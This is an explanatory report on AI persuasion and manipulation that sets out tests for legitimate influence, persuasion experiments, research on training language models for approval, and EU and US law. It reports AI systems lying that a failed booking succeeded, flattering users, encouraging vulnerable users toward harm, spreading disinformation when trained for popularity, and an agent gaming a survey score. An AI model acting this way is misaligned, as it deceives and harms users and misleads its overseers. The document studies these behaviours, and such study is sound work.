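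The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests this danger is real. In the four weeks before the hidden persuasion began, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale as they got used to it. Eight weeks later, those whose chatbot had been secretly arguing against their views rated it as slightly more biased than the others did, but they trusted it about as much, even though the hidden persuasion was a serious reason for distrust.

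A company whose AI agent persuades people to trust AI also has a conflict of interest, because it gains whether or not its products deserve that trust. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* observes that misplaced trust can be valuable to people in the business of duping others. The same lecture says that nobody can obtain trust by direct methods, because the other person decides whether to give it. An agent can raise a trust score directly, but a higher score may mean only that people have become easier to fool.

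O'Neill's argument allows some attempts to increase trust. If doctors ignore a reliable system for detecting cancer, patients may suffer, so a hospital has good reason to tell doctors how well the system works. The hospital could publish the system's error rates, let independent auditors test it, and show doctors which kinds of scan it often misreads. The hospital could judge this campaign by checking whether doctors accept the system's correct findings and reject its mistakes. If the tests show that the system is unreliable, doctors ought to trust it less, and a good campaign would help them do so.

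## Which tests separate acceptable from manipulative targeting?

The hospital could defend its campaign because it told doctors the truth, explained what it wanted from them and would have changed its advice if the detection system had done badly. Much the same questions arise about a vaccine advertisement, a party's leaflet or a social media feed. Six of them make a reasonable set of tests:

1. Accuracy: are the claims accurate and fairly selected?
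2. Reasons: does the method work by giving people reasons?
3. Openness: could the influencer disclose the aim and the method, and would they be willing to?
4. Evidence: would the target change if the evidence did?
5. Accountability: did someone accountable choose the target, and can people contest it?
6. Refusal: can people refuse, leave and hear rival views?

Each test is a yes or no question, and one with several parts gets a yes only if every part does. An emotional message can pass the reasons test if the emotion fits the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only when the evidence withstands a person's scrutiny. An investigator could therefore give people time and the opposing arguments, then see whether the effect persists. For accountability, people need more than an address for complaints. *Regulating for AI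 Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", with a set timetable and remedies tied to public reasons.

### Eight cases

The answers depend on details, so the table assumes a specific version of each case. The cigarette warning shows a common harm of smoking. The clinic books each patient a vaccination appointment and tells them how to cancel it. The chatbot's owner has secretly instructed it to argue for one side of a policy dispute. The engagement feed comes with a chronological alternative. The depolarising feed demotes hostile political posts for every user without telling them.

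| Case | Accuracy | Reasons | Openness | Evidence | Accountability | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic cigarette warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covert anti-drug scripts | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Default enrolment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True one-sided advertisement | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concealed persuasive chatbot | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No | No |
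| Engagement feed | Unclear | No | Yes | No target | No | Yes |
| Unannounced depolarising feed | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Vaccine agent | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. The clinic's default makes no explicit claim, but patients may take it as a recommendation, and the clinic does recommend the vaccine. The depolarising feed hides insults, which give people no reasons, but it may also hide justified anger, which does give people reasons.

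The number of tests a message fails doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The one-sided advertisement fails two, yet hardly anyone thinks the party should withdraw it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan has suggested that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Voters expect a party to leave out its rival's best figures, which the rival can supply, but patients don't expect their clinic to leave out figures in this way.

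The tests also overlap. All three cases that fail on openness fail on accountability and refusal too, because people can't contest or refuse influence they don't know about. Secrecy therefore tends to do more damage than any other single failure.

The vaccine agent's only definite failure is that its target stays at 75% whatever regulators discover. But the three answers of "unclear" are hardly reassuring, because they result from the agency leaving the choice of messages to software. The agency can't say whether its campaign is manipulative until somebody reads what the agent has sent.

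### Which tests are necessary?

A man who writes an honest letter to a newspaper in favour of lower taxes does nothing wrong, even if nobody elected him and no evidence would change his mind. He fails the tests of accountability and evidence, but those failures matter more when the influencer claims expertise or controls what other people see. A health agency that ignores new evidence, for example, misleads everyone who trusts its advice to be current. It therefore makes sense to treat failures of evidence and accountability as aggravating factors, whose weight grows with the influencer's power. For a government or a dominant platform, passing both tests is almost necessary for its influence to be acceptable.

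Openness does seem necessary in every case, as long as it means being willing to explain rather than announcing every detail. Suppose a health service's website lists the clinics with the shortest queues first, without saying so. The order influences where visitors go, though few notice it. This ordering would fail Bovens's stricter requirement, since even a watchful visitor couldn't detect it. But the staff would explain it to anyone who asked, and nobody has grounds for complaint. The company with the depolarising feed, by contrast, has decided not to tell people about something many of them would want to know.

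A campaign can be open and still be manipulative. Suppose a health agency texts unvaccinated parents every morning to say that most of their neighbours disapprove of them. The claim is true, elected officials approved the campaign and announced it on television, the agency would stop if the vaccine proved unsafe, and any parent can block the number. The campaign is still manipulative because it fails the test about reasons, although it passes all the others. A neighbour's disapproval may be a reason to book an appointment, but it is no reason to think the vaccine is safe. A parent who starts telling pollsters that it is safe because of these texts has given in to pressure.

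The clinic's default also fails the reasons test, but few people would object to it. The difference is that it doesn't change patients' opinions. The reasons test therefore seems necessary for influence on attitudes, but not for every influence on behaviour.

People must be able to reject a message, because targeting them without that option is closer to coercion. Nobody may make false claims, but the duty to select facts fairly is stricter for people who present themselves as impartial and for anyone whose audience is unlikely to hear the other side.

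### Where the tests conflict

Openness can have drawbacks. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but one group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions. Those instructions covered which position to argue for and how to persuade people, and they required the chatbot to hide its attempt to persuade.

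Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, by 13.1 with the label alone, and by only 6.3 among people who had seen the instructions. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Those who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it.

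People who know that someone wants to persuade them may dismiss even good arguments, so the half of the effect that disclosure removed wasn't necessarily all manipulation. The disclosure also revealed an order to conceal the aim, which would put most people off and which an honest campaign would never have given. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of revealing that order from the effect of the rest of the disclosure. Even so, a campaign that needs the missing 6 points depends on people not knowing what it is doing. An influencer who expects disclosure to halve the effect has a strong motive to keep quiet, so if openness were just one consideration to weigh against results, influencers would often sacrifice it.

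Accountability can conflict with following the evidence. If a legislature approves a target of 75% and regulators confirm a heart complication the next week, the target stays out of date until the legislature meets again. If the agent can lower the target itself, it will respond faster, but no accountable person will have chosen the new figure. Officials could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which findings should suspend the campaign.

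A more complete account may also give people less to reason with. A leaflet listing 40 side effects is fairer than a single photograph, but a tired parent may read none of it. An agency doesn't have to choose between the tests here, since it can send a short message with the most important risks and a link to the rest.

### Attitudes that facts cannot settle

The accuracy and evidence tests work best for attitudes like belief in a vaccine's safety, which people can check against trial results. Evidence also limits how far an honest campaign can go. If the heart complication proved common in young men, no honest campaign could get 75% of them to call the vaccine safe. But no discovery could show that Democrats ought to rate Republicans at 50 degrees instead of 30, or that 55% of voters ought to support a tax plan.

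Such attitudes still rest partly on factual beliefs. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences depend partly on beliefs, and cite their earlier finding that students changed their preferences about education once someone corrected their mistaken theories. A man may dislike the other party's voters because he thinks half of them support political violence. A campaign can tell him the true figure, and he may then like them better. If he still dislikes them for their views on immigration, he hasn't made a mistake that needs correcting.

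Beyond that point, accuracy is a weak test, because two campaigns could move his rating in opposite directions using only true stories. He can still ask whether they told him what they were doing and who gave them the right to do it, so openness and accountability matter more for warmth towards a party or support for a policy than for vaccine safety. A platform would need little justification for quietly moving the correct opening hours of polling stations to the top of everyone's feed, but a great deal for quietly making its users fonder of a party, even if every post it showed them was true.

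Influencers may be tempted to present the second kind of target as the first. A minister might say that support for her pension reform is low only because people misunderstand it. Pollsters can test this by asking voters factual questions about the reform. If those who answer correctly are no more supportive than the rest, misunderstanding is probably not the explanation, and the minister should stop calling her campaign public information.

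### What would people think with better information?

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging AI-generated statements by their effects on people, not by anyone's intentions. His standard is what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to lead her to a choice that, under those conditions, she would consider worse than the one she would have made without the statement.

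Suppose a mother thinks there is an 80% chance that a vaccine is safe for her son, and would say 88% after studying the evidence. A message that brings her to 85% passes, but one that brings her to 99% fails because it leaves her 11 points from her informed view instead of 8. The vaccine agent would not be penalised for the second message, since its score never falls when people become too confident.

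The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well. She might read everything and still think the vaccine too risky. A regulator might call that irrational and want to hide the side effects for her own good, but on this account hiding them would be deceptive, because it would move her further from the view she would reach herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's suspicion that two well-known economists called certain marketing practices manipulative because they thought the customers' choices irrational. Tarsney's account helps answer such complaints because it compares customers' choices with their own informed judgement, not an economist's.

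Tarsney's standard is deliberately stricter than the one people apply to each other. A carmaker may boast of a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a better one. Tarsney thinks society can tolerate this because buyers have learned to allow for it and because people are roughly equal in their ability to mislead each other. Both conditions may fail for AI systems. The advertisement about hospital waiting lists would probably count as deceptive if an AI wrote it, since viewers who also saw the neighbouring states' figures might think better of the governor. Tarsney would have other AI systems add the missing context instead of banning the advertisement. He would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of its prompt, much like the instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed to their third group.

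Tarsney admits that researchers could not test every AI system this way, because testing even one would take thousands of hours of work. Testing one campaign on one question is more manageable. An agency could give a few hundred randomly chosen people a weekend with the evidence and experts who disagree. If 70% of them then called the vaccine safe, the agency would have good reason to doubt its target of 75%.

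Another objection is that effects alone can't distinguish deception from a mistake. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) makes this criticism of behavioural definitions and proposes looking for internal states that work like beliefs and desires. A chatbot that misstates a side effect because of an error in its training data misleads the parent just as much as one that does so to win her over. The difference may not matter to an agency deciding whether to withdraw the message, but it should affect whether the agency trusts the chatbot's next answer.

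A more basic problem is that the standard ignores how a campaign influences people. Tarsney focuses on whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. The daily texts about disapproving neighbours could therefore pass if most parents would have chosen the vaccine after studying it. An exaggerated story could also pass as an influence on that choice, though it would still deceive parents about how common the illness is. His proposal is more convincing as an extra check on the beliefs and choices a campaign produces than as a replacement for the tests of reasons and openness.

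### How did the attitude change?

Suppose two men begin the year rating their warmth toward the other party's voters at 20 degrees and end it at 40. One suspected that he had been unfair, so he subscribed to a newspaper those voters read and went to some of their meetings. The other used a feed that a company had secretly rearranged. A survey would record the same change in both men.

In process-based accounts of legitimate value change, legitimacy depends on how far each man directed the change himself, and whether he could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. The first man could have cancelled his subscription at any time, but the second didn't know there was anything to stop. Applying this test doesn't require deciding whether 40 degrees is better than 20. That is an advantage, because when a man's values change, so does the standard by which he judges the result. He may now think he has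 become fairer, though he might once have said he had gone soft.

Many cases fall in between, as when a feed happens to show someone the other side's views and she then chooses to follow the people who hold them. The ability to stop also can't be an absolute requirement. A man might sensibly choose to give up some control by committing to a month at a retreat, because he knows he would otherwise leave after three days.

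Kanwal and Tran consider the process and also set limits on the result. One of their conditions is that people endorse the change afterwards, judging by their new preferences. This protects people who come to regret what a system did to them, but not someone whom a feed has turned into a fanatic, because he will probably be glad of it.

They therefore also limit how far a system may move people. At each step, the gap between a person's expected preferences and those he would have had under some baseline must stay below a fixed maximum, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a budget. If the feed left the second man 1 degree warmer than he would otherwise have been after one month, 2 degrees after two and 3 degrees after three, it would have used 6 units of the budget. Such a cap could prevent sudden or extreme changes, but it treats an honest argument and a secret instruction alike, and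 would allow any secret steering that stayed small enough.

A more cautious rule would accept an influence only if its outcome were at least as good as that of doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests giving weight to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. This seems better because it would let a man say that he wants to hear from the other side but doesn't want anyone to rearrange his feed without telling him. The company would have to ask him first, which would meet most of the requirements of the openness and refusal tests.

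### Can a good result excuse a failed test?

If an exaggerated story would save 500 children, insisting on strict accuracy can look like caring more about keeping one's own conscience clear than about the children's lives. Anyone who thinks other considerations can outweigh the wrong of manipulation has to admit that saving 500 lives might do so.

The argument fails if an honest campaign would do nearly as well. Disclosure halved the effect of the chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, so an open campaign would have to reach about twice as many people to produce the same total shift. Reaching more people costs money, but avoiding that expense is a much weaker justification than saving children. The promised benefit is also often uncertain. The officials behind the anti-drug campaign expected good results too, and the feeds that reduced partisan dislike had no clear effect on support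 for violence.

Tarsney also worries about who decides what counts as a good result. People often disagree about this, so allowing AI systems to mislead them for their own good would in effect promote the beliefs and values of developers or regulators. Where people agree, he thinks such paternalism is generally unnecessary. This is too optimistic, since many smokers agree that they ought to quit and still fail. But a smoker can ask for a chatbot that nags and flatters her, and her consent removes most of the objection.

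If the unannounced depolarising feed does less harm than the engagement feed it replaces, that is a good reason to change the ranking. It doesn't justify the secrecy, because the company could have announced the change.

In a real emergency, a government might still decide to run a campaign that fails one of the tests. It should then get approval from someone outside the campaign, set an end date for the exception, and tell the public afterwards what it did.

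## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for moving an attitude score?

An AI agent working towards a survey score may break a rule without anyone having decided to, whereas officials who break the same rule in an emergency at least know they are breaking it. The score can rise without anyone changing their mind. It can also rise because the agent changed people's minds by improper means, and it will look the same as if the agent had persuaded them honestly.

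### Better answers, same beliefs

The hypothetical vaccine agent can commission surveys, so it could get closer to 75% just by changing how pollsters ask the question or count the answers. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of adults called the COVID-19 vaccine safe and 10% were not sure. Leaving out those who were not sure would raise the 65% to 72%.

The survey result also depends on who replies. Suppose the agency contacts 1,000 people, of whom 620 think the vaccine is safe and 380 don't, and half of each group answers. The result is 310 out of 500, or 62%. If months of messages annoy the doubters so much that only 103 of them answer, the result is 310 out of 413, or 75%. A comparison group would not reveal the problem, because only people who had received the messages would have stopped answering. The agent could cause this without planning to, by keeping the messages that came before the best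 survey results, even if an independent pollster ran the survey.

People may also give the answer they think the pollster wants. Suppose the agent tests two messages on 100 parents each. A summary of the trial data convinces four parents, so "safe" answers rise by four. A message saying that responsible parents trust the vaccine convinces only one but leads seven others to hide their doubts, so "safe" answers rise by eight. The agent will choose the second message because it raises the score more, even though it convinces fewer parents.

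This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The survey may have been a fair guide to parents' beliefs until the agent began choosing messages by their effect on survey scores.

One way to check a survey answer is to see whether people act on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind researchers ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option, or read cards that favoured one option. Afterwards they gave their view again and faced choices that seemed real, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

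When the researchers told the model to manipulate people about supplements, more participants switched their stated preference than after reading the cards. But the numbers willing to pay for a trial or consult an adviser did not differ significantly. On policy and health, participants in India strengthened their existing views less often than those elsewhere, yet they were more likely to act. These results show that a survey score can be a poor guide to what people will do. The participants' answers may still have been sincere, since someone can have a real preference that is too mild to pay for.

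### The same score by worse means

The DeepMind researchers distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in trying to get around a person's reasoning, which is objectionable even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person forms a belief or makes a choice that is against their interests.

To estimate process harm, the researchers had a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. When they told Gemini to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation, 8.8% still did.

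The researchers used changes in people's beliefs or behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm, although honest persuasion can cause such changes too. On public policy, the two versions of the model were about equally successful. They would have received similar survey scores, even though one used manipulative cues more than three times as often.

Manipulation sometimes helped. The version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views about investments and changed more people's minds about supplements. The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success. An agent rewarded for the score would have a reason to manipulate people where it worked. It might also keep manipulating them where it made no difference, because doing so would not lower its reward.

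Attitudes tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to fear with people it was already failing to persuade.

### Competing for an audience

The DeepMind researchers did not train Gemini on the results of these conversations. Doing so could make matters worse, because training reinforces whatever works, including methods nobody expected. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that developers have trained programs to play Go better than they can themselves. A model trained to persuade might similarly exploit weaknesses in people's judgement that its developers don't understand.

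El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each time, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 people with different biographies. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

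According to the paper's summary, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains in these figures are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so a 4.9% gain means winning about 55% of them. The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and some started from very low levels. In the election figures, the 4.9-point gain was Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's. The sales figures combine results from two training methods. The table matches each model's gain with its own change in false or misleading claims, using the variant that learned from the audience's comments.

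| Task and model | Gain over the untrained model (points) | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% before, 2.6% after |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% before, 1.3% after |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% before, 6.4% after |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% before, 7.2% after |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% before, 5.5% after |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% before, 4.8% after |

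In five of the six rows, training for popularity made false or misleading claims more common, although nobody had asked for them. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular. Most messages still contained no such claims, and some of the errors were small. For example, one post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 when the news story said at least 78.

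The size of the effect depends heavily on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, election disinformation did not rise on average, though populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still did. They tested only the sales pitches, not the campaign statements, on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a model for making things up. That might not be enough to keep a model accurate, since Hackenburg and colleagues found the same tension between persuasion and accuracy in conversations with real people.

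### Training for approval

Rewarding a system for users' approval sounds safer than rewarding it for changing their minds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this approach by training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in most situations.

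In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight or make a similar booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it for themselves, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The rating, which was meant to measure whether the user had received good help, measured only whether the user thought so. When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to believe, however extreme.

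The most worrying result came from conversations in which simulated users discussed personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. Most users gave better ratings to sensible advice, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A vaccine campaign's average score would hardly reveal such a pattern. If the agent talked to a million parents and manipulated 2% of them, or 20,000 people, an investigator who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no manipulation.

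Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering people or telling them what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem either. After training with 2% of such users, the model scored no worse on them than before. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

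No real people took part in these experiments. The researchers' descriptions of the vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without those hints. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour but were still small by current standards.

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

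Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case shows that users can approve of a model during testing even though its developer soon decides that the model is bad for them. It does not prove that the ratings alone caused the problem, since OpenAI had made several changes at once.

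### Changing the person who gives the score

A system that earns approval by changing what people approve of creates a deeper problem. In the usual mathematical model of AI training, a fixed reward function gives each action a number, and the system looks for the actions with the highest expected total. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* lets that number also depend on a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can then change how the person will score its later actions. A system has an influence incentive if every way of getting the highest total makes the person's state of mind develop differently than if the system had done nothing.

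The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first he gives it 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it 100 points for each additional theory and −100 for leaving him alone.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. If it shows him a conspiracy theory in every round, its total is −100 points after the first round, then rises by 100 in each later round because Bob has changed. Leaving him alone would add 10 points per round. Showing him conspiracy theories, which the original Bob most wanted the system not to do, gives the higher total from the third round on. After ten rounds, the system has 800 points instead of 100.

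Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000, to reflect how much Bob hates conspiracy theories, would only delay the result, because the system would still come out ahead by the 13th round. The original Bob could keep increasing the penalty to prevent this, but the changed Bob could then increase his own scores in response, and this could go on indefinitely. It is also doubtful that points from two such different states of mind can be added.

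The vaccine agent has an even stronger incentive to change people, because its reward is the attitude itself. Bob can at least make the system that changes him lose 100 points at first, but the vaccine agent loses no points for frightening a parent into calling the vaccine safe, even if the parent would hate being influenced that way.

### Why Bob's original preferences are not enough

The obvious remedy, judging everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, can cause what the researchers call "reward lock-in". If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses it, the system will keep him one. Even if he later stopped believing the theories by chance, it would try to make him believe them again, because it would still be optimising for his old preferences.

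Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also give a system a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

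Changing how far ahead the system looks does not reliably help either. A system that considered only the next two rounds would leave the original Bob alone. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which people enjoy briefly before they lose trust in the system's recommendations. A system that looks further ahead can account for that loss.

The researchers compared eight objectives and found that each either allows bad influence or is too cautious to be of much use:

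| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Their preferences at the end | It can change Bob at once, because his original objections no longer count |
| Their preferences at the start | It keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, or makes Derek a poet |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | It still makes Derek a poet |
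| Their preferences at each moment, without changing how those preferences develop | It can often do nothing at all |
| Their preferences now, looking only one step ahead | It shows them clickbait |
| One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick, and the system may still make Derek a poet |
| Every set of preferences they might have, each at least as well as doing nothing would | It can often do nothing at all |

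These toy examples use invented numbers, so they show what could go wrong with each objective, not how often it would. A designer might also find an objective that suits a particular product. The paper argues more generally that no formula based only on the numbers can always give the right answer.

To show this, the researchers keep Bob's numbers and change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can encourage her to exercise. She would then give it −100 points for doing so. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she gives it 100 points and wants it to keep encouraging her, even on days when she is tired. Many people would approve of what the trainer does to Diana and object to what the other system does to Bob, but a formula that uses only the scores must give the same result in both cases.

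The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory about which wishes should count. A friend can do this partly because she knows whether she is recommending exercise or conspiracy theories.

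## What do laws and AI developers' rules already forbid?

If no formula based only on people's scores can tell good influence from bad, somebody has to set limits outside the formula, and legislators and AI companies have started to do so. Most of their rules concern serious harm, election campaigns or hidden sponsors, so an AI agent that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people may break none of them.

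### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. And they must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

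The condition about techniques is fairly broad, since the Act's preamble covers both methods that people don't notice and methods that they notice but can't resist. European legislators therefore agree with Klenk that manipulation need not be hidden. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". If the vaccine agent learned to exaggerate because exaggeration raised its score, the agency could not escape the ban by saying that it had only asked for a higher score.

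The condition about behaviour is harder to meet. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Telling a pollster that a vaccine is safe is hardly a decision in the way that booking an injection is. A campaign that changed only survey answers might therefore fall outside the ban, however dishonest it was.

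The preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of health and money, and includes harm that builds up over time. A mother who has her child vaccinated because of an exaggerated story has a complaint, but if the vaccine is good for the child, she probably can't show this kind of harm. Hiding the heart complication, however, could cause it. If the complication affects one in 20,000 young men, and the agent persuades a million of them to get vaccinated without mentioning it, about 50 will fall ill. Each man's risk was small, but the harm to those 50 is serious, and a court could well decide that the agency had broken the law.

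A political campaign that gains one percentage point among ten million voters may not injure anyone in this way, since the people it wins over don't lose money or fall ill. The article mentions harm to groups, so a lawyer could argue that the electorate was the victim, but she would still have to show that the campaign had appreciably impaired people's decisions. That is difficult when most of them did not change their minds. Unlike this ban, Benn and Lazar's objection that a few people are gaining power over millions doesn't depend on finding an injured person.

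The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, which do not bind the courts, discuss the technique, the distortion and the harm separately. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the ban. If a European army used AI to run a campaign like the Pentagon's against the Chinese vaccine, the ban might not apply.

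### Europe's rules for models, advertisements and feeds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the problem of scale more directly. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Its definition covers strategically distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, including in large populations. But the code is voluntary, and developers who sign it commit to assessing and reducing the risk, not to refusing particular campaigns. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since August 2026.

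The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires advertisers to label political advertisements and disclose who paid for them. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as religion or health. These rules would make it harder to promise lower taxes to one group and more hospital spending to another without anyone noticing. They also led Meta and Google to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, which leaves small parties with fewer ways to reach voters.

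Official public information is generally exempt, so the regulation would not cover an ordinary vaccine campaign, but it could cover one designed to win a referendum on compulsory vaccination. To keep its campaign outside the regulation, an agency would have to stop its agent from mentioning the referendum, even if mentioning it raised the score.

The Digital Services Act regulates the platforms that carry such messages. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services, including their recommender systems, endanger elections, public debate or public health, and must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Act doesn't forbid platforms from influencing attitudes, and a company might cite these duties as a reason to demote partisan insults. But it could not do so in complete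 secrecy, because platforms must explain the main criteria for their rankings in their terms and conditions. Few users will read that explanation, so a platform can comply while most users remain unaware of what its feed does.

### The American approach

American law is much more reluctant to interfere. The Supreme Court gives political speech its strongest protection under the First Amendment. In 1995 it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and in 2012 it held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection simply because it is false. In 2024 a majority of the justices said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. Fraud and defamation remain illegal, but a general law against manipulating voters would be hard to defend in court. It is less clear how far the First Amendment protects words that an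 AI system selected and no person reviewed.

This caution is reasonable because a government with the power to punish manipulative political speech would be tempted to use it against its critics. But it also means that voters must rely on rivals and journalists to expose a misleading campaign, and neither can do so if the campaign takes place in private conversations.

The government can argue for its own policies. The main restriction on what it may say comes from the ban on unauthorised publicity, which made the anti-drug campaign's unattributed news reports illegal. A federal health agency that hid its role in the vaccine agent's messages would risk breaking the same ban. An exaggerated message under the agency's own name would not be covert propaganda, because readers would know the source.

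### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

AI companies can forbid more than American legislators can, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A more specific rule, which neither users nor outside developers can override, forbids the model to help anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to that rule in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

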